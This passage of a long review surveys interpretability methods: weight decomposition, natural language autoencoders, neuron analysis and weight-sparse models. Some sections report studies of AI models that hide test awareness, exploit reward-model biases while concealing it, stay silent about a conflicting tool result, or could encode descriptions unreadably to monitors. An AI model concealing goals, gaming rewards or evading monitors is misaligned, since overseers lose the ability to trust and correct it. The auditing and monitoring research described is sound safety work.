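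The comparison covered transcoders, adversarial decomposition and a model trained from scratch with sparse weights. For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, the method needed a few thousand tokens to reach the accuracy that the others reached with roughly a million. The result was similar for one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B. Adversarial decomposition never became accurate enough to compare, so the researchers substituted a version trained on local outputs. On simple tasks such as choosing the right pronoun, circuits made of the new units needed fewer connections for the same performance. Counting connections favours this method because it was built to have few of them, but its circuits generally needed fewer units too.

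When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries on 16 million tokens reduced it to 3.44, about the same as the loss of the model trained with sparse weights. But this fine-tuning improves next-token prediction, not agreement with the original weights, so a circuit found afterwards may not exist in the original GPT-2.

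### The distance to 10 billion parameters

| Method | Largest model decomposed whole | Largest model decomposed in part |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 67 million parameters | Qwen3-8B, one matrix, unreadable |
| Targeted | None, by design | 85 million outside the embeddings |
| Activation-supported | GPT-2 small | Qwen3-8B, one matrix |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | GPT-2 small | Qwen3.5-27B, one matrix |

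The largest whole-model results are therefore about a hundred times too small, and the 27-billion-parameter result covers one matrix out of hundreds.

For adversarial decomposition, the compute-intensive step is working out which subcomponents each token needs. A separate transformer predicts this from the activations of every layer. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. At six operations per parameter per token, training this network alone took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, while training the language model took about 2 × 10¹⁹. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, the most compute-intensive set of sparse autoencoders took 2 per cent of the model's training compute.

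Each training step also runs the altered language model at least four times, once with random strengths and three times for the adversary, and deeper models may require more runs. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend an importance network at least half as deep as the model. At half the depth and its present width relative to the model, the network for a 10-billion-parameter model would have about 36 billion parameters. The team hopes to reduce the computation with better adversaries and ways of predicting importance. Training one matrix at a time avoids most of this computation, but it doesn't test whether the parts work together in the whole model.

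## Compressing activations into written descriptions

Dictionaries and weight decompositions produce parts that someone still has to label. A natural language autoencoder compresses activations into ordinary text, which people can read directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They used it on commercial Claude models, whose sizes are undisclosed but far too large for weight decomposition.

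### How the method works

One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a written description z. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns z back into an activation, AR(z). Training minimises

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

over many activations and the descriptions sampled for them. Both vectors have length 1, so the error equals 2(1 − c), where c is their cosine similarity. The team reports the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/L₀, where L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation.

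The verbaliser receives a prompt to describe a vector, in which the activation replaces one token's embedding. The reconstructor has only the model's layers up to the one under study, which is usually about two thirds of the way through. It reads the description, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

At first the verbaliser generates nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. The team therefore began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and wrote short summaries of what a language model would need in order to predict the next words. The team then fine-tuned the verbaliser to turn each activation into its summary, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this fine-tuning, the reconstructions typically explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in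 the activations.

The next stage uses reinforcement learning, because gradients cannot pass through sampled text. For the open models, the verbaliser samples several descriptions of one activation, and the reward for each is its negative reconstruction error. If the cosine similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the rewards are −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, and training makes the first description more likely and the last less likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. By the end of training, the autoencoders explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

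Nothing in the loss requires readable text, and the two copies could develop a private code. Training therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward:

reward = −‖h − AR(z)‖² − βD

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbaliser's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the penalty as a trade-off between reconstruction and staying close to the initial writing style. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the variance explained fell only slightly, so a private code probably contributed little to the reconstruction.

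The descriptions are short enough to count as compression. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 500-token description takes at most 8,600 bits, compared with 115,000 for an activation of width 7,168. But the encoding and decoding require two language models.

### What it found in Claude

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, however, and the model still answered in Russian when the team replaced it with "champagne". After seeing similar patterns in five transcripts, the team suspected faulty training examples in which only the prompt had been translated into English. They looked for such examples and found them.

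The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 internally represented being tested without mentioning it in its output. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that this flagged 26 per cent of transcripts from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16 per cent from a test of destructive coding, and under 1 per cent from real conversations.

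These rates moved as expected when the researchers steered the model's activations towards or away from a direction representing being tested. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rates or left them unchanged. The measure therefore tracks something relevant, but its percentages can't be read as how strongly the model believes it is being tested. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's written reasoning did. A sample of fifty random tokens could easily miss the short passage where the model mentioned a test, but the descriptions of tokens beside that passage showed no sign of this awareness either.

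To test whether descriptions relate to what the model does next, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the descriptions mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and called the difference between the results Δ. They then changed the real activation to

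h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the commonest endings, but the edit worked only about half the time and some lines came out garbled.

In another experiment, the prompt offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions made odd answers more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit did not contain the new answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur on Anthropic's public service.

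The auditing benchmark used a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Earlier researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models (models that score answers during training). They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of habits such as adding chocolate to recipes, without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in under 3 per cent without one, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders gave the agent latents for individual biases, but none for reward-model bias in general.

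The descriptions did not help the agent find many more of the individual habits. When it could search only the pretraining text, it found the invented study so easily that the descriptions added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from an autoencoder trained at a later layer named specific biases but not their common cause.

### Compared with a sparse dictionary

A dictionary can express only what its latents cover, and rare concepts often have no latent. Text can describe almost anything, and readers can understand it without studying a latent's strongest examples. But a verbaliser can make things up. The description for one passage about Korean history included a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. False claims about the text remained about equally common throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific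 details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

Written descriptions also take far more computation than encoding activations with a dictionary. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Released verbalisers generate about 130 tokens per activation (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026, *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*), so describing one token's activation takes roughly 130 times as much computation as running the model on that token. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, encoding the activation with a dictionary of 65,536 latents would add less than 1 per cent to the computation of running the model.

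Choosing which token positions to describe can reduce the number of descriptions needed. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions and trained a simple ranker to choose positions from the layout of the conversation. They counted a success when at least one description mentioned the threat they were looking for. On three of their four datasets, describing the top 5 per cent of positions achieved 95.8 per cent of the success rate from describing them all.

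Finally, a description covers one activation and does not explain how one state leads to the next. In one test, the researchers rigged a code-execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance, but the team needed an attribution graph to check that this answer had outweighed the tool's.

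Activation oracles are a related, supervised method. Researchers train a language model to answer questions about activations using examples with known answers, so a user can ask, for example, whether an activation contains signs of a test. But the question can also lead the model to guess a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their verbalisers into oracles and found that simple rewording could shift scores by 10 per cent. Oracles that had first learned to reproduce the preceding text often did as well as these with less computation.

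### Whether good reconstruction means a true description

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description identifies an activation. For example, a description might read "this state fires on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The second half is a claim about what the state does, and a false claim that led to the same reconstruction would earn the same reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that editing "rewarded" to "penalised" changed the model's behaviour, but reply that the evidence came from that change, not from the reconstruction score.

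They propose testing a sample of such claims by intervention, reporting them separately from the identifying details, and requiring stronger checks when more is at stake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already treat descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that there may be no independent answer to check against for hidden goals or deception in a real model.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, makes the point mathematically. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts. If the verbaliser applies σ to its output and the reconstructor first undoes it, then

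(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

where AV is the verbaliser. Every reconstruction stays the same, although a person may now read entirely different claims. The proof doesn't show that training produces such codes, but an experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï describes, comes close. They gave one autoencoder a warm start on implausible descriptions. It ended up explaining 68 per cent of the variance, against 70 for a standard one, while a language model judged only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, against 7.6.

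Denamganaï then tested whether descriptions help a reader tell true accounts from false ones. The test used about 95 conversations for each of two models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a true account and up to eight rivals with one or two false details. Another language model had to pick the true one. The score is

gain = (A − F)/(1 − F)

where A is the share of rivals ranked below the true account, with ties counting half, and F is the same share when the evidence comes from a different conversation.

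| Evidence given to the judge | Gain, Qwen2.5-7B | Gain, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | 12% | 26% |
| Activation oracle | Not tested | 19% |
| Logit lens | At most 7% | At most 7% |
| Full transcript | 99.7% | 100% |

Readers of the descriptions did much better at identifying which conversation an account came from, which fits Šekrst and Geld's argument. But the transcript contains every detail by design, while each description covers one activation near the end. A linear probe on Qwen's activation gained only 17 per cent, so the activation may not have contained some of the details. The oracle was also given only a generic request to describe the text, not the specific questions it was trained for.

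A second test is more worrying, because the descriptions left out information that the activation contained. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint. In some cases the hint changed the answer, and in the controls it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. On two benchmarks, a linear probe at one position ranked a hint-driven case above a control 72 to 73 per cent of the time for Qwen and 76 to 87 per cent for Gemma. None of the descriptions at that position, 465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, mentioned a hint, though descriptions at other positions might have.

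### Whether the verbaliser only reconstructs nearby text

An activation contains a lot of information about the words just before it, so a verbaliser could score well by guessing those words. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives some evidence for this. On Qwen3-8B, a reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64 per cent of the variance. A natural language autoencoder given activations from 12 positions explained about 80 per cent, and its descriptions copied an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with about three for the standard version. A method can therefore explain much of the variance with little information beyond the recent text.

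Torrielli and colleagues have the clearest evidence that descriptions can contain more than information from nearby text. They used three fine-tuned copies of each of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each copy hints at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") but never uses it. They gave all three copies the same text, which contained none of the words, and used the original model's verbaliser to describe their activations. The descriptions included the copy's own word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and another copy's word at 2.8 per cent at most. Nearby text cannot explain this difference, although it may still account for much of the content of a typical description.

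### Transfer to fine-tuned models

Those results also suggest that a company need not train a new autoencoder for every version of a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using 20 secret-word copies of each of the same four models. They measured how much the variance explained changed from each original model to its copies.

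| Model | Prompts about the secret | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.31 | −0.08 |

Transfer was worst for the largest model, partly because fine-tuning had moved its activations furthest, but its descriptions still explained about as much variance as those of the original Qwen model. All these copies had received only light fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, the original autoencoder reconstructed activations too poorly to be usable.

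Blasi Núñez and colleagues also subtracted the original model's activations from a fine-tuned copy's and had the verbaliser describe the difference. An agent used these descriptions to try to work out what three harmful versions of Qwen2.5-7B had learned, such as giving risky financial advice. The agent's average score was 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. It averaged 3.2 with an activation oracle, 3.6 with an existing method for comparing activations, and 1.8 when it could only question the models. The descriptions usually opened with the genre of the text, and the agent often took the genre for the main finding.

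### The November evaluation

Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom had worked on the original method, asked whether better reconstruction makes an autoencoder more useful for audits. They trained several versions on Qwen3-8B, with three random seeds each. In one test, Qwen guessed a blogger's age, an essay writer's native language or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed more accurately from a few descriptions than from the text. The descriptions revealed knowledge that Qwen did not state when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so descriptions have less room to improve stronger models' accuracy on this test.

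All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 training steps. By step 500, reconstruction was still improving, but the descriptions had become worse at revealing a book's period and the methods Qwen used on mathematics problems. Longer training may replace details that help an auditor with details that contribute more to reconstruction.

Bazzani and Mossing improved most scores by feeding activations from 28 layers and a learned summary of earlier positions into the verbaliser, and by briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training. These changes did not help the verbaliser detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, but Denamganaï used probes to find such information in two other models.

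The reward for true claims worked only in a short final phase. Applying it throughout training made false claims rarer, mainly by making the descriptions vaguer. For a notice that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the standard autoencoder's description mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the description from the autoencoder rewarded throughout training mentioned no university.

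## Using the model's own neurons instead of a learned dictionary

Dictionaries, weight decompositions and text autoencoders all require extra training and lose something of the original model. The model's own neurons require no extra training, and together they give each MLP block's output exactly. Researchers moved away from neurons because they seemed uninterpretable, but in late 2025 and 2026 several groups returned to them with better tools and newer models, and found far more of them interpretable than expected.

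### The classic evidence from image models

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, now disputes evidence that he helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons for later neurons to read. In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no other published circuit that appears to store a feature this way.

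He attributes much of the rest to the architecture. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the model with ordinary improvements from later designs, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had neurons for specific cars. This is evidence against the idea that networks combine unrelated things in one neuron because they have too few neurons, since the smallest versions should then have done so most.

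By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another early image model, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. The two results are compatible if AlexNet has faults like InceptionV1's, but testing that would take another retraining experiment.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

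Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a model uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can also be polysemantic because the model's features are perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Superposition is also possible when every neuron has a single meaning. The 31 million neurons of A.X K2 write to a stream of only 7,168 numbers, so their output directions have to overlap. A large weight between two readable neurons can therefore be meaningless, a problem that Turner and colleagues call interference.

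### What a gated neuron computes

Many recent language models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of the incoming vector x:

g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU(g) is g/(1 + e^(−g)), which is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. The neuron multiplies its fixed output vector by a = SiLU(g) · u and adds the result to the residual stream. If g is 5 and u is 4, a is about 19.9. If u is −4, a is about −19.9. If g is −5 and u is 4, the gate is nearly closed and a is only about −0.1.

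A gated neuron can thus push strongly in either of two opposite directions, and each push has its own trigger, as Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out. When the gate is open,

a ≈ gu = ¼ [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

so a is large and positive when x lies along w_up + w_gate, and large and negative when x lies along w_gate − w_up. These two directions are roughly perpendicular, so a single label for the neuron would mix two separate triggers. Researchers therefore label the two signs, or poles, separately.

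In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. An OpenAI project he started in 2023 found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

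The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. A neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly for MAGA hats and people around him, and a *Titanic* neuron fires weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata's tools also made some neurons appear to have a second job when they didn't. For example, the *Titanic* neuron often fires just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. He advises readers to treat the figure as a rough guide, and it is too imprecise to compare closely with scores from other studies.

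### Testing neurons in a 35-billion-parameter model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the essay's claims more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. Neurons could have failed as units if they rarely had an identifiable role, if they fired strongly on inputs too varied for any short description, or if their descriptions were too vague to predict when they fire.

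The team first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every forward pass, which raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. On the earlier illustrative loss curve, a 2.9 per cent rise, from 2 to 2.058, is equivalent to training the model with about 31 per cent of the compute. The test measures only how few neurons the model needs at a time, so a network of meaningless units could pass it.

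To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced the circuit around each one, meaning the earlier neurons that drove it and the later neurons that used its output. They then grouped similar circuits into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for the vast majority of the neuron's effect. A neuron for Colorado, however, also had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

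Grouping texts by circuit is better than comparing the texts themselves, because texts that look unrelated can activate a neuron for the same reason and with the same effect. But a clustering method may find a few tidy groups for almost any direction. The paper therefore includes random directions as baselines, and having few modes is evidence in favour of neurons only if random directions have more.

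AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** Given a description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, though. The label "Colorado" would distinguish a passage about Denver from a recipe even if the neuron responded to the whole American West.
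- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the team put these predictions into the model in place of the real values. In the high-activation range, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron.
- **Synthesis.** From the descriptions, the system wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A badly wrong description would be unlikely to do this.

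Simulation is the most informative of the three because it tests the strength of activations as well as their presence, and measures the result by the model's own performance. It still reveals little about weak activations, where descriptions are least precise.

All three depend on the text used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that unfamiliar inputs show whether an explanation is useful, and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens that make models behave oddly, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This is a fair challenge, since unexpected behaviour was one of the original reasons for interpretability research.

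### Circuits made of neurons

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had made the case for neurons a year before Goodfire did. In work first released in November 2025, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with sparse autoencoder latents in Llama 3.1 8B. One of their tasks was to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". The score m is the difference between the model's outputs for the right and wrong verbs. The researchers ranked all the units by their estimated effect on m, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. They then computed

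faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m_none is the score with every unit at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the model's full preference for the right verb. They also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit to its average values, after which the preference should vanish.

Earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, each of which sums contributions from thousands of neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own values, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap with autoencoder latents by using a better method to estimate each unit's effect. Like an attribution graph, this method holds the nonlinear steps fixed for a given input. It needs one backward pass, while their version of the older method needs ten. About 200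 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, much the same as the autoencoder latents.

They also traced the Dallas question from the attribution graph work and found 257 neurons with strong effects. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions by hand, and these fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer as expected. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

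This is good evidence that individual neurons can have clear causal roles, but the 23 were chosen partly because they were readable, and the other 234 are also part of the circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Shone and Dunlap, in the first of their two posts from the Anthropic Fellows programme, looked at what neurons output as well as when they fire. With the Jacobian lens, they found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one asking who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing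 many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

A neuron that fires for twenty reasons can pass the 1 per cent test, as long as it writes one concept each time. The test is therefore useful for finding out what a neuron did on a given prompt, but predicting when it will fire still requires the full list of reasons.

The second post tests practical uses. Neurons chosen without training detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model's behaviour with them worked about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The same approach suggested that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested hide hazardous cybersecurity knowledge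 instead of removing it.

### Transcoder latents that match neurons

If neurons are good units, a transcoder might relearn them. To find out what transcoders add, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the 50 or so strongest signed neurons in a layer for each token, which turns the MLP block into a narrow transcoder. On Gemma 3 4B, this worked very badly at first, with a reconstruction error greater than the variance of the true output. They then trained one matrix to correct the pruned output, which brought the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, although the reconstruction was still worse.

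Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore has little effect on the model's behaviour. But the comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the team trained the matrix partly to match the original predictions, whereas standard transcoders are trained only to reconstruct. Their other tests divided as follows.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognising known concepts from a few units | Neurons equal or better for all eight transcoders |
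| Having a unit that fires on a specific two-word phrase | Transcoders 75.6% of phrases, neurons almost none |
| Clear meaning in the strongest activations | About equal |
| Clear meaning across the whole range | Transcoders better |
| Replacement score of attribution graphs | Gemma Scope transcoders better, TopK ones not |

Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for neurons inside 13 published transcoders for dense models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They counted a latent as a match if its encoder pattern and decoder direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same signed neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma models, the share of latents that matched rose from 5.9 per cent in the smallest model to 37.1 per cent in the largest. The matching latents fired more than ten times as often as the others, so they accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of all latent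 activations. Almost no latents matched in early layers of the two 4-billion-parameter models they examined closely.

The matching latents also behaved more like the original block than the others did. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the block's. The similarity was the same using only the matching latents, and about 0.05 using only the others. A similarity of 0.3 is not high, so even the matching latents reproduce the block's local behaviour only roughly.

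They draw a similar conclusion from training with different random seeds, but the evidence here is weaker. Two transcoders with a million latents each shared about 22,000 latents, close to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons. But only 10,500 of the shared latents matched neurons, so more than half remain unexplained. The result is clearer for transcoders with 32,000 latents, where 7,600 of the 9,800 shared latents matched neurons.

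Some neurons are polysemantic, and a learned dictionary such as a transcoder can still help to separate their meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons and had none specifically for red. The transcoder had latents that combined two to four neurons and clearly represented "red".

### How many neurons a larger model needs

The most direct challenge to Goodfire came on 28 November 2026, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). The study took the 2.9 per cent rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to stay within it. It covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense.

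Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed per token grows about 20-fold (36 × 21.5/37.9). This number rose in every dense family.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
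| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This finding concerns the length of an explanation. Even if all 286,000 neurons were interpretable, a full account of one token would be far too long to read. A dictionary aims to give such an account with a few hundred latents, but it introduces reconstruction error. Narrow questions need far fewer neurons, such as the 200 for verb agreement. A fixed percentage may also be a stricter standard for larger models, because their loss is already lower and matching it takes more compute.

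Part of the disagreement arises because Tigges and colleagues neither pruned nor counted their model's shared expert, which processes every token. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent. inneratom-ai calculates that their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons once the shared expert is included. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12 per cent is enough to stay within the budget.

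Routing can also make neurons in mixture-of-experts models look more selective than they are. If the gating function sends an expert mostly numbers, every neuron in it will seem to specialise in numbers. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the model's own routing. The neurons looked almost as selective on these groups, so much of their apparent selectivity in these models came from sorting similar tokens together.

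Nobody has yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that researchers also disagree about whether routing in general follows subject matter or token identity. Even where routing accounts for most of the neurons' selectivity, they are still selective in use, because they never process the tokens routed to other experts. Routing cannot explain Cammarata's 90 per cent, since Qwen3-32B is a dense model. For that claim, inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study.

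### Training models with mostly zero weights

Researchers can train a model to have readable parts instead of looking for them in a finished model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) introduced one way to do this, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives the details. In an ordinary model, each neuron connects to every number in the residual stream. OpenAI forced most weights to be zero during training, which left each neuron with only a few connections.

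For each of several simple tasks, the team then removed as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance on the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. To check that the model relied on these circuits, the team deleted only the circuit for each task, and performance fell sharply.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. A weight in an ordinary model can play a different role in each of many circuits. In a weight-sparse model trained on code, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models such as Pythia 70M.

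Models with fewer nonzero weights are less efficient. They predict text less well for their size, and GPUs are built to multiply full blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little time. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the team had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which Transluce traced neurons is more than a hundred times larger.

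To study existing models, the OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected them with "bridges", linear maps that convert one model's activations at a given layer into the other's form. Training requires text prediction to work along mixed paths, such as one that starts in the dense model, crosses to the sparse one and returns. A researcher could then find a readable part in the sparse model, change it, and carry the change over to the dense model. But good predictions along mixed paths show only that the two models' activations are interchangeable for predicting text. The two models could still compute those activations differently between bridges, so a circuit found in the sparse model remains a hypothesis about the dense one until an intervention on the dense model confirms it.

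## Testing dictionaries and the labels given to their latents

A latent labelled "sentiment" might predict whether a film review is favourable, and strengthening it might make a model write more favourable reviews. Neither result shows that the model uses this latent when it judges a review itself. In their survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore separate four claims about a dictionary. It may recover a structure that researchers know in advance, such as the features behind artificial data. Its latents may have labels that correctly predict when they fire or what they do. It may identify mechanisms that the original model uses. Or it may be useful for a particular task. They also rank the evidence that researchers offer:

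| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label describes a latent | Selected examples on which the latent fires | The label predicts firing on new examples | The label also survives hard negatives and distinguishes the latent from similar ones |
| A latent predicts something | A correlation in the training data | Accuracy on new data, compared with a baseline | Generalisation, equal supervision for the baseline, checks for confounding |
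| A latent has a role in a mechanism | It fires alongside other latents | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Controls for reconstruction error, tests of alternative pathways |
| A latent controls behaviour | A few chosen successes | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Matched baselines, tests of robustness and persistence |

The ranking leaves out recovery, which researchers can measure directly if they know the right answer. The ranking applies to individual claims, so one study can have strong evidence that a latent controls behaviour but weak evidence for its label. A label based on the examples that activate a latent most strongly starts in the first column, however plausible it sounds.

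### Scoring labels by machine

The simplest automatic test of a label is detection, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 of the passages on which a latent fired most strongly. A second instance of GPT-4o-mini then used the label to sort 100 passages, 50 that activated the latent at various strengths and 50 random ones that did not. The score is the share of passages sorted correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

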